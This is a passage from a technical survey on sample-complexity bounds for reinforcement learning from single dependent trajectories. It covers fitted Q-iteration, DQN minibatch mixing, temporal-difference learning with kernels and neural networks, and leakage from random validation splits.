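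The other remedy is to prove a bound that holds for every $Q$ in the class at once, so it no longer matters how the data influenced $Q_{k-1}$. For a class of $N$ functions, the union bound covers pairs of functions, one for the target and one for the fit, so $\log N$ becomes $2\log N$. Reuse therefore roughly doubles the data required, whereas splitting the path multiplies it by the number of rounds. In the memorizing example, $\log N$ is so large that the bound correctly gives no useful guarantee.

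The martingale argument also applies after this change. For each fixed $Q$ in the class, the noise is a martingale difference sequence, so the noise bound from the section on correct models holds with $N^2$ in place of $N$ and still does not involve a mixing time.

### Fitted policy iteration on a single path

*Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration* (Antos, Szepesvári and Munos, 2007) gives the first finite-sample bound of this kind for one trajectory, continuous states and a policy other than the one that produced the data. Its algorithm differs from fitted Q-iteration. In each round it takes the greedy policy $\pi$ of the previous estimate and looks for a function $f$ that comes as close as possible to satisfying $f=T^\pi f$, where $T^\pi$ is the Bellman operator for evaluating $\pi$.

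Minimizing the average of $\big(f(X_t)-R_t-\gamma f(S_{t+1},\pi(S_{t+1}))\big)^2$ over the path can select the wrong function, because this average also contains the variance of the next value. If the next value is 0 or 10 with equal probability, the variance adds 24.5 to the expected loss of the correct $f$ at $\gamma=0.99$, and a flatter, wrong function may have a lower loss. In fitted Q-iteration, the target uses the fixed function $Q_{k-1}$, so the variance is the same for every candidate and does not affect which one minimizes the loss. Antos and colleagues remove the variance from the first loss by subtracting the loss of a second function $h$ fitted to the same targets. Both losses contain the same variance, so it cancels.

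They assume that the path is stationary, that $\beta(k)$ decays exponentially, and that the recorded policy takes every action with at least some fixed probability in every state. For $\beta(k)\le Ce^{-bk}$, the part of the policy error that comes from finite data is, up to constants,

$$\frac{\sqrt{D\log n+\log(K/\delta)}}{n^{1/4}},$$

multiplied by $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ and the square root of a concentrability coefficient. Here $n$ is the length of the path and $D$ measures the capacity of the class. Halving this error takes about 16 times as much data.

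The proof cuts the path into blocks and uses a Hoeffding-type inequality, which bounds the squared residual by a term of order $1/\sqrt n$. Taking the square root gives the rate $n^{-1/4}$. Antos and colleagues think this rate is "only a proof artifact" and expect that another technique would give $n^{-1/2}$ if the approximation error is multiplied by a factor slightly above 1.

The number of rounds $K$ enters the bound only through $\log K$. With two actions and 20 linear features, $D=160$. At a million steps, $D\log n$ is about 2,200, and going from one round to 1,000 adds about 7. Even the $\log K$ term is avoidable. The proof bounds the probability of a single event that concerns all functions in the class at once, then adds that probability once for every round. Adding it once is enough, because if the event doesn't occur, the bound holds in every round.

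The capacity $D$ has to cover the policies as well as the value functions. A greedy policy changes its action where one function overtakes another, so Antos and colleagues measure the complexity of the sets $\{x:f_1(x)\ge f_2(x)\}$ by their VC dimension, which they call the VC-crossing dimension. This dimension can be infinite even when the pseudo-dimension of the class is at most 3, and they leave the case of neural networks open. For ReLU networks it is finite because the difference of two such networks is a ReLU network of twice the width, so the bound on the pseudo-dimension from the section on network size applies with about twice as many weights.

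### Fresh samples, and rewards without discounting

Fan and colleagues draw new, independent transitions in every round, so their analysis does not have to handle dependent or reused data. With $n$ samples per round, smoothness $s$ and $d$ inputs, their policy error falls like $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$ up to logarithmic factors, which is the best rate for a single regression. They expect that an analysis like that of Antos and colleagues would extend the result to a fixed data set.

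*On the Global Convergence of Fitted Q-Iteration with Two-layer Neural Network Parametrization* (Gaur, Agarwal and Aggarwal, 2022) also draws new samples in every round. It replaces the training problem with a convex one, which is possible for two-layer ReLU networks with enough units, so it does not have to assume that training finds the least-squares minimizer. Both papers need a source of independent transitions, such as a simulator that can start in any state.

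Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration*, drop the discount factor and aim for the highest long-run reward per step, as in the tabular method in the blocking section. Without discounting, $T$ no longer shrinks distances, and repeated application may not lead to a good policy. Lee and Ryu therefore multiply the fitted function by $k/(k+2)$ after round $k$, which is a form of weight decay. The policy error is then at most a constant times

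$$\frac1K+K\max_k\|\varepsilon_k\|,$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ is the regression error of round $k$. To bring the policy error down to $\varepsilon$ one needs about $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, each with an error of order $\varepsilon^2$. The number of rounds takes over the role of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Lee and Ryu's results require only that the best policy has the same average reward from every starting state and that an undiscounted version of the equation $Q^*=TQ^*$ has a solution. Both hold if some policy leads from any state to any other. They reuse one data set in all rounds, which adds a second covering number to the logarithm. In the version that also re-centres the function after every round, the number of samples grows like $\varepsilon^{-4}$ for independent transitions and like $\varepsilon^{-8}$ for one exponentially $\beta$-mixing path. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, this means 10,000 and 100 million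 samples, ignoring constants. Without re-centring, the rates are $\varepsilon^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon^{-12}$, because the estimates may grow with the number of rounds.

This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of dependence, because the two bounds are proved with different tools. For independent data, Lee and Ryu use Bernstein's inequality with localization, which gives a squared regression error of order $1/n$. For the single path, they use Hoeffding's inequality on blocks, which gives $1/\sqrt n$. Hoeffding's inequality would also give $1/\sqrt n$ for independent data, and the exponent would double in that case too.

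They also assume Bellman completeness for their strongest results. Chen and Jiang conjectured that learning from fixed data requires this assumption, and Lee and Ryu cite a later proof by Foster and co-authors that no guarantee with a polynomial number of samples is possible without it.

### DQN with dependent minibatches

Halgryn and colleagues keep the structure of Fan and colleagues' proof but let the samples within a minibatch depend on one another. They measure this dependence by $\tau$-mixing, the condition that involves only smooth functions of the future. Each round fits a ReLU network exactly to a minibatch of $n$ transitions from the replay buffer.

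Their first result concerns the sampler. Suppose that it never picks a transition twice, that it returns the transitions in their original order, and that its choices don't depend on the data. Then two samples that are $\ell$ places apart in the minibatch are at least $\ell$ steps apart on the trajectory, so the coefficient of the minibatch satisfies

$$\tau_{\text{batch}}(\ell)\le\tau_{\text{path}}(\ell).$$

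If the trajectory is exponentially $\tau$-mixing, the minibatch is too, at the same rate. On bounded spaces, an exponentially $\beta$-mixing trajectory is also enough. Uniform sampling without replacement, with the batch sorted afterwards, and sampling blocks of consecutive transitions both qualify.

The usual DQN sampler draws with replacement and in random order, so it can put two copies of the same transition far apart in the batch, where the dependence should have disappeared. A batch of 10,000 from a buffer of a million contains about 50 duplicate pairs on average. Sorting the batch, by contrast, doesn't change a least-squares fit.

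The proposition does not account for how replay spreads the samples out. For the two-state chain with switching probability 0.05, it bounds the coefficient between neighbours in the batch by 0.9. If the batch is a sorted uniform sample of 10,000 from a million steps, neighbours are about 100 steps apart, and the average coefficient is 0.08. Such a batch estimates the mean state about as accurately as 8,500 independent samples.

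The main theorem allows targets $TQ$ that are compositions of smooth functions, each of which may depend on only a few variables or have inputs that fill only a low-dimensional set. Let $s$ and $d$ be the smoothness and dimension of the hardest component, the one with the largest $d/s$. For $n$ samples per round, the policy error is at most

$$C\,\frac{\phi\,|\mathcal A|^{1/2}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\frac{\log^3n}{n}\Big)^{\frac{s}{2s+2d}}+\frac{4\gamma^{K+1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}R_{\max},$$

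where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. The exponent for independent data is $s/(2s+d)$, so the dimension counts twice. For $s=2$ and $d=4$ the exponents are $1/6$ and $1/4$. Without constants and logarithms, a regression error of 0.1 takes 1,000,000 samples with dependence and 10,000 without.

A useful guarantee for the policy requires far more samples. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\phi=1$, a policy error of 10 requires a regression error of 0.0005. By the same formulas, each round then needs about $10^{13}$ independent samples or $6\times10^{19}$ dependent ones. For comparison, the replay buffer of the original DQN held a million transitions.

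The theorem also treats $Q_{k-1}$ as fixed in every round. Minibatches from one buffer overlap, so $Q_{k-1}$ depends on some of the transitions used in the next regression. A bound that holds uniformly over all $Q$ in the class would handle this dependence, but it would double the log covering number.

### The dependence in three simulated tasks

Halgryn and colleagues tested their assumption on CartPole, FrozenLake and LunarLander. They measured dependence in trajectories from fixed, fully trained policies and, separately, in the minibatches that DQN used during training. Their measure compares the distribution of later observations given a short stretch of recorded history with the overall distribution of those observations. It can be computed from finite data, and they present it as a substitute for the $\tau$ coefficient, not an estimate of it.

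On the trajectories, the decay looked roughly exponential in FrozenLake and LunarLander, but not clearly so in CartPole, the slow case in the first section. A good policy keeps the pole nearly still, so a state is plausibly a good predictor of much later states. The sampler proposition therefore doesn't give exponential decay for the CartPole minibatches.

The estimated dependence within minibatches decayed approximately exponentially in all three tasks, including CartPole. Lag is measured here in batch positions rather than time steps, and the block sampler can put large gaps between neighbouring blocks. The decay supports the assumption about the regression data more directly than the proposition does. But as the previous section showed, weak dependence between neighbours in a batch doesn't make the batch as informative as independent data. The abrupt drops in the curves at lag 107 for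 the minibatches and lag 479 for the CartPole trajectory are artefacts of the estimator.

### Where the doubled dimension comes from

Halgryn and colleagues attribute the slower rate to overlapping information in nearby samples, which reduces the effective sample size. But the effective sample size in their proof is of order $n/\log n$, which can slow the rate by only a logarithmic factor, so the change in the exponent has another source.

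The proof has to control $N$ averages at once, one for each function in a cover of the network class. For independent data, the probability that an average lies more than $u$ standard errors from its mean falls about like $e^{-u^2/2}$. The concentration inequality that Halgryn and colleagues take from earlier work on $\tau$-mixing data gives only a bound of $e^{-cu}$ with a constant $c$. The difference is modest for a single function, but for $N=e^{100}$ functions the union bound needs each failure probability to be about $e^{-100}$. That requires a deviation of about 14 standard errors with the normal tail and 100 with the exponential tail when $c=1$.

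The largest deviation therefore grows like $\log N$ instead of $\sqrt{\log N}$. With localization, the deviation for a function at distance $r$ from the truth is proportional to $r$, so the regression error $r$ satisfies, up to the logarithm of $n$,

$$r^2\lesssim r\,\frac{\log N}{\sqrt n},\qquad\text{that is}\qquad r^2\lesssim\frac{(\log N)^2}{n}.$$

The bound of Fan and colleagues has a capacity term of $\log N/n$, which is about $M^2/n$ for a network whose width times depth is $M$. Here the capacity term is $M^4/n$, and balancing it against the approximation error $M^{-4s/d}$ gives the theorem's squared error rate of $n^{-s/(s+d)}$. With $s=2$, $d=4$ and a million samples, the prescribed $M^2$ is 100, compared with 1,000 for independent data.

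Independent samples are a special case of $\tau$-mixing data in which every coefficient is zero. Their true rate is known to be better than the exponent $s/(2s+2d)$, which the proof gives for them too. So at least in this case, the whole loss comes from the inequality.

The same holds for exponentially $\beta$-mixing trajectories, which the sampler proposition also covers. The theorems of Brown and of Kohler and colleagues in the section on network size keep the exponent $s/(2s+d)$ for such data, up to logarithms or an arbitrarily small loss. The table compares the proofs for $s=2$ and $d=4$, including logarithms from dependence but omitting constants and logarithms from the network.

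| Proof | Error of one round | Samples for error 0.1 | Samples for error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent data, Fan and colleagues | $n^{-1/4}$ | 10,000 | 100 million |
| $\beta$-mixing, blocks with localization | $\big(n/(\ln n)^2\big)^{-1/4}$ | 2.1 million | 62 billion |
| $\tau$-mixing, Halgryn and colleagues | $(n/\ln n)^{-1/6}$ | 17 million | $3\times10^{13}$ |
| $\beta$-mixing, blocks with Hoeffding, as in Antos and colleagues | $n^{-1/8}$ | 100 million | $10^{16}$ |

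All four rows are upper bounds, and the differences between them reflect how loose each proof is. Showing that dependence increases the number of samples needed by a polynomial factor would require a lower bound, meaning a family of exponentially mixing problems on which every method needs that many samples. Halgryn and colleagues don't give one. For data that are $\tau$-mixing but not $\beta$-mixing, such as the digit-shifting process, their rate may be the only one available for these networks, and it is not known whether it can be improved.

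The weaker condition requires a larger gap between samples. Because $\tau$ concerns smooth functions, the proof multiplies the coefficients by the steepest slope that a network in the class can have. Four layers of width 10 with weights up to 10 allow a slope of up to $10^8$. At a decay of $0.9^k$, compensating for this takes about 175 additional steps between samples. Halgryn and colleagues treat the slope as a constant, although the network grows with $n$. If the number of layers stays fixed, the number of additional steps is logarithmic in $n$. Their theorem also permits networks that grow in depth, and for these it can be a power of $n$.

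Two smaller steps in the proof need repair. The function class has one network per action, so the logarithm of its covering number is proportional to $|\mathcal A|$. The proof squares this logarithm, which gives a factor of $|\mathcal A|$ in the final bound, where the theorem has $|\mathcal A|^{1/2}$. The proof also scales every function in the cover by the largest distance from any of them to the truth, then replaces that distance with the fitted function's distance, which may be far smaller. Scaling each function by its own distance fixes this without changing the rate in $n$.

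### Noise that depends on the state, and policies that change

Halgryn and colleagues assume that the noise $\xi_i=Y_i-(TQ)(X_i)$ is independent of the state and action $X_i$. This is almost never true in a decision process. Independence would require the noise to have the same spread at every state and action, for the $Q$ of every round. For example, a robot near the edge of a table might fall off with probability 0.1, after which its value is 0 instead of 50. With $\gamma=0.99$, the noise there has a standard deviation of about 15. In the middle of the table, the next value is nearly certain and the noise is close to zero.

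The proof probably doesn't need an assumption this strong. Since targets and values are bounded, the noise is bounded at every state, and Brown's theorem requires only that it have mean zero given the current input. The assumption is also too weak, because it doesn't restrict how the noise at one step relates to the noise at the next. If the same random shift, independent of all the inputs, were added to every target, each noise term would satisfy the assumption, but least squares would learn the shifted function however long the path. The martingale property rules this out in a decision process with $Q$ fixed, but the regression theorem as stated doesn't assume that property.

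The trajectory must also be stationary, which means it comes from one fixed policy running in equilibrium. DQN changes its policy throughout training, and Halgryn and colleagues list this as a limitation. This may do little harm to the regression itself, because old transitions remain correct examples and, under Bellman completeness, the function class can fit old and new data together. Brown's theorem already allows the input distribution to drift.

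Drift matters more for concentrability, because the data have to cover whatever any sequence of policies might visit. The trained policies in the trajectory measurements were greedy, so all but one action in each state have probability zero in the data, and the concentrability coefficient is infinite. A long recording of such a policy may satisfy the mixing assumption and still give no guarantee. Halgryn and colleagues suggest using a weaker requirement from research on fixed data sets, under which the data need to cover only the state-action pairs that a single good policy visits.

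## Temporal-difference learning from a single path

For one fixed policy with known rewards, the Bellman operator is

$$(Tf)(x)=r(x)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[f(X_{t+1})\,\big|\,X_t=x\big],$$

and the value function $V$ is the only function with $V=TV$. A class that lacks $V$ therefore contains no solution of $f=Tf$. Temporal-difference (TD) learning looks for the function $f^*$ that satisfies $f^*=\Pi Tf^*$, where $\Pi$ replaces a function with the closest one in the class, in mean square under the stationary distribution. This $f^*$ is the projected fixed point. The TD rule in the section on training order moves towards it one transition at a time. Least-squares TD (LSTD) solves for it directly, by finding the $\hat f$ for which a regression of $r(X_t)+\gamma\hat f(X_{t+1})$ on $X_t$ gives back $\hat f$.

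For the two-state chain with switching probability 0.05, reward equal to the state, and $\gamma=0.9$, the value function is $V(x)=5.26\,x$. The class of functions $bx$ contains $V$, and LSTD estimates $b$ by $\hat b=1/(1-0.9\,\hat a)$, where $\hat a$ is the path average of $X_tX_{t+1}$. The section on correct models showed that $\hat a$ is as accurate on a path as on independent pairs, so the expected squared error is about $118/n$ in both cases.

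If the class contains only constants, the projected fixed point is 0, and LSTD returns the average reward divided by $1-\gamma$. The expected squared error of this estimate is $1{,}900/n$ on the path and $100/n$ with independent data, because slow switching makes the variance of the average reward 19 times larger.

### Martingale noise and Bellman residual

The two cases differ in the error that remains at the projected fixed point. At step $t$ the target misses the prediction by

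$$r(X_t)+\gamma f^*(X_{t+1})-f^*(X_t)=m_t+a(X_t),$$

where $m_t=\gamma\big(f^*(X_{t+1})-\mathbb E[f^*(X_{t+1})\mid X_t]\big)$ comes from the random transition and $a=Tf^*-f^*$ is the Bellman residual. The first part is martingale difference noise, so it averages out as fast as independent noise. The second part is zero if the class contains $V$. Otherwise it depends on the state and persists as long as the state does. With the class $bx$ the whole error is martingale noise, and with constants it is all residual, $a(x)=x$.

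LSTD's targets depend on $\hat f$ itself, which the previous section showed to be risky when the same path is reused for several rounds of fitting. The risk is smaller here because the equation is linear in $f$, so the proof can evaluate the noise at $f^*$, which does not depend on the data. The remaining term is the difference between the path's version of the linear equation and the exact one, applied to $\hat f-f^*$, and it becomes negligible after a burn-in.

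### Kernel estimators on one path

Duan and Wainwright (2022), in *Policy evaluation from a single path*, turn this split into a theorem for kernel classes. A kernel measures how similar two states are, and the class consists of weighted sums of similarities to given states. Linear functions of $d$ features are a special case. Computing the estimate from a path of $n$ steps requires solving one linear system with about $n$ unknowns.

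Their mixing condition requires that, from every state, the next state is drawn from the same fixed distribution $\nu$ with probability at least $1/\tau_*$. For the two-state chain, $\tau_*=10$. The proof uses this condition to split the path into independent pieces by Nummelin splitting, with the whole state space as the region. The condition is strong. For example, a robot that moves a few centimetres per step violates it for every finite $\tau_*$, because no location can be reached in one step from every state.

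For $d$ features and one-step targets, Theorem 1 implies that with high probability, after a burn-in, the squared distance between $\hat f$ and $f^*$ is at most

$$\frac{c\,\kappa^2\,d\log^2 n}{(1-\gamma)^2\,n}\Big(\sigma_m^2+\tau_*\,\|Tf^*-f^*\|^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance of the martingale noise and $\kappa$ bounds the standardized features. The mixing time multiplies only the residual. In effect the noise gets $n$ samples and the residual $n/\tau_*$. Richer kernels have infinitely many features of decreasing weight. If the weights fall like $j^{-2\alpha}$, the same two terms appear, raised to the power $2\alpha/(2\alpha+1)$.

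Theorem 2 is a lower bound for any method. Let $\sigma^2$ be the average variance of $V$ at the next state and $\varrho$ the distance from $V$ to the class. For chains with $\tau_*\ge1/(1-\gamma)$ and a limited range of $\varrho$, no method can guarantee a squared distance from the best approximation of $V$ below the order of

$$\Big(\frac{\sigma}{1-\gamma}+\sqrt{\tau_*}\,\varrho\Big)^2\frac dn,$$

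where $d$ is now the number of kernel features that matter at that sample size. As in the lower bound of Bresler and colleagues for regression, the proof builds chains that are too similar to tell apart from $n$ steps but visit the states with slightly different frequencies. This shifts the best approximation if the class cannot represent $V$.

Duan and Wainwright present the dependence on $\varrho$ as a fundamental difference from ordinary regression. It does distinguish their setting from regression under the usual bounds, but not from regression on a trajectory with a misspecified model.

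### Looking further ahead

A path also allows targets that add up several recorded rewards before using an estimate. With look-ahead $K$ the target is

$$r(X_t)+\gamma r(X_{t+1})+\dots+\gamma^{K-1}r(X_{t+K-1})+\gamma^Kf(X_{t+K}).$$

The true value function satisfies the corresponding equation for every $K$, but the projected fixed point changes with $K$. An error in $f$ enters the training target with weight $\gamma^K$ instead of $\gamma$, so the bound's amplification factor falls from $1/(1-\gamma)$ to $1/(1-\gamma^K)$. For $\gamma=0.9$, the factor is 10 at $K=1$, 2.4 at $K=5$ and 1.5 at $K=10$. TD($\lambda$) averages over all look-aheads with weights proportional to $\lambda^{K-1}$, and its factor is 1.9 for the same $\gamma$ and $\lambda=0.9$.

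Longer targets are noisier. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true value at the next state, the target noise in the theorem is $0.9\,\sigma$ for one step and $5.9\,\sigma$ for ten steps. Multiplying each by its amplification factor gives $9\,\sigma$ in both cases. Longer look-ahead therefore reduces the amplification of the residual but leaves the martingale part of the bound unchanged.

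To test this, Duan and Wainwright simulated a chain on the interval $[0,1]$. At each step, the state moves to the other half of the interval with probability $1/(2\tau_*)$, and its position within the resulting half is redrawn at random. An angle in the definition of the kernel controls how poorly the class approximates $V$. They used $\gamma=0.9$ and 15 path lengths from 1,096 to 73,130 steps, and averaged each point over 5,000 trials.

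The first experiment compared a single path with independent pairs of successive states, using one-step targets and $\tau_*$ of 27.3 or 201.7. When the class contained $V$, the two kinds of data gave nearly the same error beyond a certain sample size, even for the slower chain. When $V$ was far outside the class, the single path gave a larger error at large sample sizes, and the gap was larger for the slower chain.

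The second experiment compared look-aheads of 1, 5 and 10 on single paths. Longer look-ahead reduced the error substantially when the class was wrong and $\tau_*$ was 201.7. It made little difference when the class was correct and $\tau_*$ was 201.7, or when the class was wrong and $\tau_*$ was 2.

The first two functions in their class, the constant and the reward, are enough to see why. Up to scale the reward is 1.26 in the first quarter of the interval, 0.70 in the second and $-0.98$ in the second half. The values are 9.7, 9.1 and $-9.4$, because the chain stays in a half for about 400 steps. A multiple of the reward that is large enough to match the gap between the halves exaggerates the gap between the first two quarters. For this two-function class and long paths, the errors are:

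| Look-ahead | Squared distance from fixed point to $V$ | Expected squared distance from estimate to fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | $4{,}200/n$ |
| 5 | 2.9 | $750/n$ |
| 10 | 2.7 | $460/n$ |

One-step targets with independent pairs would give about $530/n$ in the last column. Ten-step targets give a smaller value even with dependent data, and they also bring the fixed point closer to $V$. No look-ahead can reduce the second column below 2.7, the squared distance from $V$ to the class.

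The theorem overstates the error from short look-ahead here. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it gives $62{,}000/n$ for $K=1$, about 15 times the actual error. It multiplies the whole squared residual by $\tau_*$, but only 4% of the residual is persistent. The rest is the difference between the first two quarters, which averages out quickly.

Look-ahead does not always help when the function class is misspecified. In the example with constant functions, the $K$-step estimate is the average reward divided by $1-\gamma$ for every $K$, up to the effect of a few steps at the ends of the path.

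### What limits the look-ahead

Theorem 1 requires $K\le\tau_*/C_\nu$, where $C_\nu$ measures how far $\nu$ is from the stationary distribution. In the simulated chain the two coincide and this limit disappears. The burn-in is, up to other factors,

$$d^2\,\frac{\tau_*+K}{(1-\gamma^K)^2}.$$

For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\tau_*=201.7$, the fraction is about 20,000 at $K=1$ and 500 at $K=10$. It reaches its minimum of about 250 near $K=37$, then grows slowly. Duan and Wainwright say these conditions are not tight.

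With a look-ahead of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, the amplification factor stays near 1 and the upper bound matches the lower bound up to logarithms. If the only assumption is that rewards are bounded, about $\tau_*$ steps are enough when $\tau_*$ is smaller than $1/(1-\gamma)$. For the two-state chain with $\gamma=0.99$, this is about 10 steps instead of 100.

Resetting the environment also reduces the residual's contribution to the bound. With episodes of $L$ steps, the factor $\tau_*$ in the bound becomes $\min(L, \tau_*)$, up to logarithmic factors. However, targets cannot look past the end of an episode, so short episodes lose part of the benefit of look-ahead.

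These results assume that the policy being evaluated also produced the data. Recorded rewards from another policy would bias a multi-step target, and Duan and Wainwright leave that case open. A user also has to choose $K$ without knowing the mixing time or the residual, both of which are hard to estimate. This problem did not arise in the simulations, where the theorem's noise level was known and used to set the regularization of the estimate.

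### Neural networks

With a network $Q(x;\theta)$ the TD update for a recorded pair of successive inputs is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\big(Q(x_t;\theta_t)-r_t-\gamma Q(x_{t+1};\theta_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta Q(x_t;\theta_t).$$

Temporal-difference learning treats the target as a constant although the target depends on $\theta$, so it doesn't follow the gradient of any loss function and can diverge with nonlinear functions.

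Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima*, showed that great width removes this problem. In a very wide network each weight needs to move only slightly for the output to change, so the network stays close to its linear approximation around the random initial weights $\theta_0$:

$$Q(x;\theta)\approx Q(x;\theta_0)+\langle\nabla_\theta Q(x;\theta_0),\theta-\theta_0\rangle .$$

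TD learning then behaves as it does with fixed random features and approaches their projected fixed point. The algorithm also projects the weights back into a ball of radius $B$ around $\theta_0$ after every update. For a two-layer ReLU network of width $m$ and $T$ independent transitions, the expected squared distance to the fixed point is at most of order

$$\frac{B^2}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T}+B^3m^{-1/2}+B^{5/2}m^{-1/4}.$$

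On a trajectory, the weights $\theta_t$ depend on $x_{t-1}$, which helps to predict $x_t$, so the average update may not point towards the fixed point. Cai and colleagues handle this with an argument that Bhandari and co-authors developed for linear TD. The argument compares $\theta_t$ with the weights $\ell$ steps earlier. If no update is larger than $\eta G$, the weights have moved by at most $\ell\eta G$ over those steps. Given everything up to the earlier step, the distribution of $x_t$ is almost stationary, so the earlier weights are nearly independent of the new sample.

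The lag $\ell$ must be long enough for the chain's distance from stationarity to fall below the step size $\eta$. For the two-state chain and $\eta=0.001$, this takes 59 steps, during which the weights move by at most $0.059\,G$. The remaining bias is of order $\ell\eta$, so the error bound includes a term proportional to the mixing time.

The argument requires updates that change smoothly with the weights, but the gradient of a ReLU network jumps when a unit switches on or off. The proof for trajectories, which covers deeper networks, therefore adds another term that shrinks with the width. Its total width error falls only as $m^{-1/6}$ and grows as the eighth power of the depth. For depth 4 and $B=1$, ignoring logarithms and constants, this error drops below 1 only when $m$ exceeds $8\times10^{28}$.

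### From 1/ε² to 1/ε

If the squared error shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, reaching a squared error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps. In *An Improved Finite-time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, Ke, Wen and Zhang (2024) reduce this to $1/\varepsilon$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, for data from a trajectory and networks of any fixed depth.

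The slower rate came from a lack of curvature. A wide network has many flat directions in weight space, along which its linear approximation doesn't change at any visited input, so many weight vectors represent the same fixed point. Earlier proofs measured the distance from $\theta_t$ to one of these vectors, which the updates don't shrink along the flat directions. Ke and colleagues instead measure the distance to the solution that matches $\theta_t$ in the flat directions. In the remaining directions, the matrix $\mathbb E[\nabla Q(x;\theta_0)\nabla Q(x;\theta_0)^\top]$ has eigenvalues of at least some $\lambda_0>0$, so each update multiplies the squared distance by about $1-2\eta(1-\gamma)\lambda_0$, apart from noise. Step sizes proportional to $1/t$ then give the faster rate.

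They treat the correlation between weights and samples with the same look-back argument. Besides a term for how well the linearized class can approximate the value function, the resulting bound contains, up to logarithms,

$$\frac{\tau}{(1-\gamma)^2\lambda_0^2\,T}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\lambda_0\sqrt m},$$

where $\tau$ is the number of steps the chain needs to come within the last step size of stationarity. This factor multiplies the statistical error even if the class contains the value function. The bound of Duan and Wainwright has no such factor in that case, so this cost probably comes from the proof, at least for methods that solve for the fixed point exactly.

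The rate also depends on $\lambda_0$, which the theorem assumes stays above a positive constant as the network gets wider. This constant can be small. If the gradients have length about 1, the eigenvalues add up to about 1, so with 1,000 distinct inputs and linearly independent gradients, $\lambda_0$ is at most about 0.001. The factor $1/\lambda_0^2$ is then at least about a million, and ignoring the remaining constants, the new bound is smaller than one of order $1/\sqrt T$ only after about $10^{12}$ steps. With continuous inputs, the eigenvalues can come arbitrarily close to zero as the network gets wider. The prescribed step sizes also depend on $\lambda_0$, so the user has to know it.

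Ke and colleagues checked the assumption with two-layer networks on two simulated control tasks, one with discrete states and one with continuous states. As the network width grew, the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue levelled off. But for the continuous task, they first divided the states into a fixed grid, which leaves a finite number of inputs.

### How wide the network has to be

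*On the Performance of Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (Tian, Paschalidis and Olshevsky, 2023) compares the trained network directly with the best network in the ball around the initial weights, instead of with a linearized one. It keeps the radius of the ball fixed as the width $m$ grows, while some earlier analyses shrink it like $m^{-1/2}$, which holds the network closer and closer to its initial weights. For data from a trajectory, the bound falls like $1/\sqrt T$, with an extra term for mixing that comes from the usual look-back argument.

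If the best network in the ball is within $\epsilon$ of the value function at every state, its squared error is at most $\epsilon^2$, but their bound on the mean squared error of TD learning never falls below order $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the best network has a squared error of at most 0.0001, while the bound is at least of order 1.

The following table gives the requirements for reaching a squared error $\varepsilon$ beyond the approximation error, without constants and logarithms:

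| Analysis | Data | Network | Steps | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Independent | Two layers, ReLU | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/\varepsilon^4$ |
| Cai and colleagues | Trajectory | Deeper, ReLU | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/\varepsilon^6$ |
| Tian and colleagues | Trajectory | Any depth, smooth activation | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Ke and colleagues | Trajectory | Any depth, smooth activation | $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |

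For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the widths range from 10,000 to $10^{12}$ units per layer. The version of DQN that learned 49 Atari games had 512 units in its fully connected hidden layer, and including the omitted factors widens the gap. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda_0=0.001$, Ke and colleagues' width term is about 4,400 at 512 units, while the values never exceed 100 in magnitude. The term falls to 1 at $10^{10}$ units, where a single matrix between two hidden layers would have $10^{20}$ weights.

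## Testing a network and its bound on dependent data

Most of the theorems above need far more data or far wider networks than anyone has, so in practice people evaluate a value network on held-out data. If nobody changes the network after seeing the test data, the bound on its expected loss has to cover only one function and needs no capacity term. But the test data must be nearly independent of the training data, and the error bar must account for dependence within the test data.

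### Why a random split leaks

A common split assigns each recorded step at random, 80% to training and 20% to testing. On a trajectory, almost every test step then has close neighbours in the training set. For example, suppose the inputs come from the chain that repeats its input with probability 0.95 and otherwise draws a new one, and a single coin flip fixes the label of each distinct input. No method can predict the label of an unseen input better than chance, so the true error rate is 50%. But 99.6% of the test steps have an exact copy in the training set, so a network that memorizes its training data has a test error of 0.2%.

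*Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues, 2026) compares random and chronological splits on 3.88 million records, taken once per second, from a Canadian icebreaker. The models predicted fuel use from speed, weather and draught. With a random split, a random forest explained 99% of the variance in the test data and boosted trees explained 98%. When trained on the earlier records and tested on the later ones, both did worse than predicting the mean of the test data, with R² scores of −0.36 and −0.10. Linear models with a penalty on large weights improved, and a physics formula with three fitted coefficients beat every tuned tree model that used the same inputs.

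Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because sailing conditions can also differ between the earlier and later months. Holding out contiguous stretches from all parts of the record would help separate the two effects.

In value learning, a random split also leaks information through the targets. A ten-step target shares nine of its ten rewards with the next step's target, so much of the same noise ends up in both the training and test sets.

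According to *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023), Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo showed that ordinary cross-validation, which splits the data at random, remains valid for autoregressive models with independent errors. Cross-validation fails when the errors are correlated, for example because the model is wrong. The result concerns models that forecast a series from its own past values, so it does not cover the memorizing network above.

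### Holding out a stretch with a gap

If the environment can be reset, the simplest test set is whole episodes held out of training. With a single path, one can train on the early part, discard the next several mixing times of data, and test on the rest.

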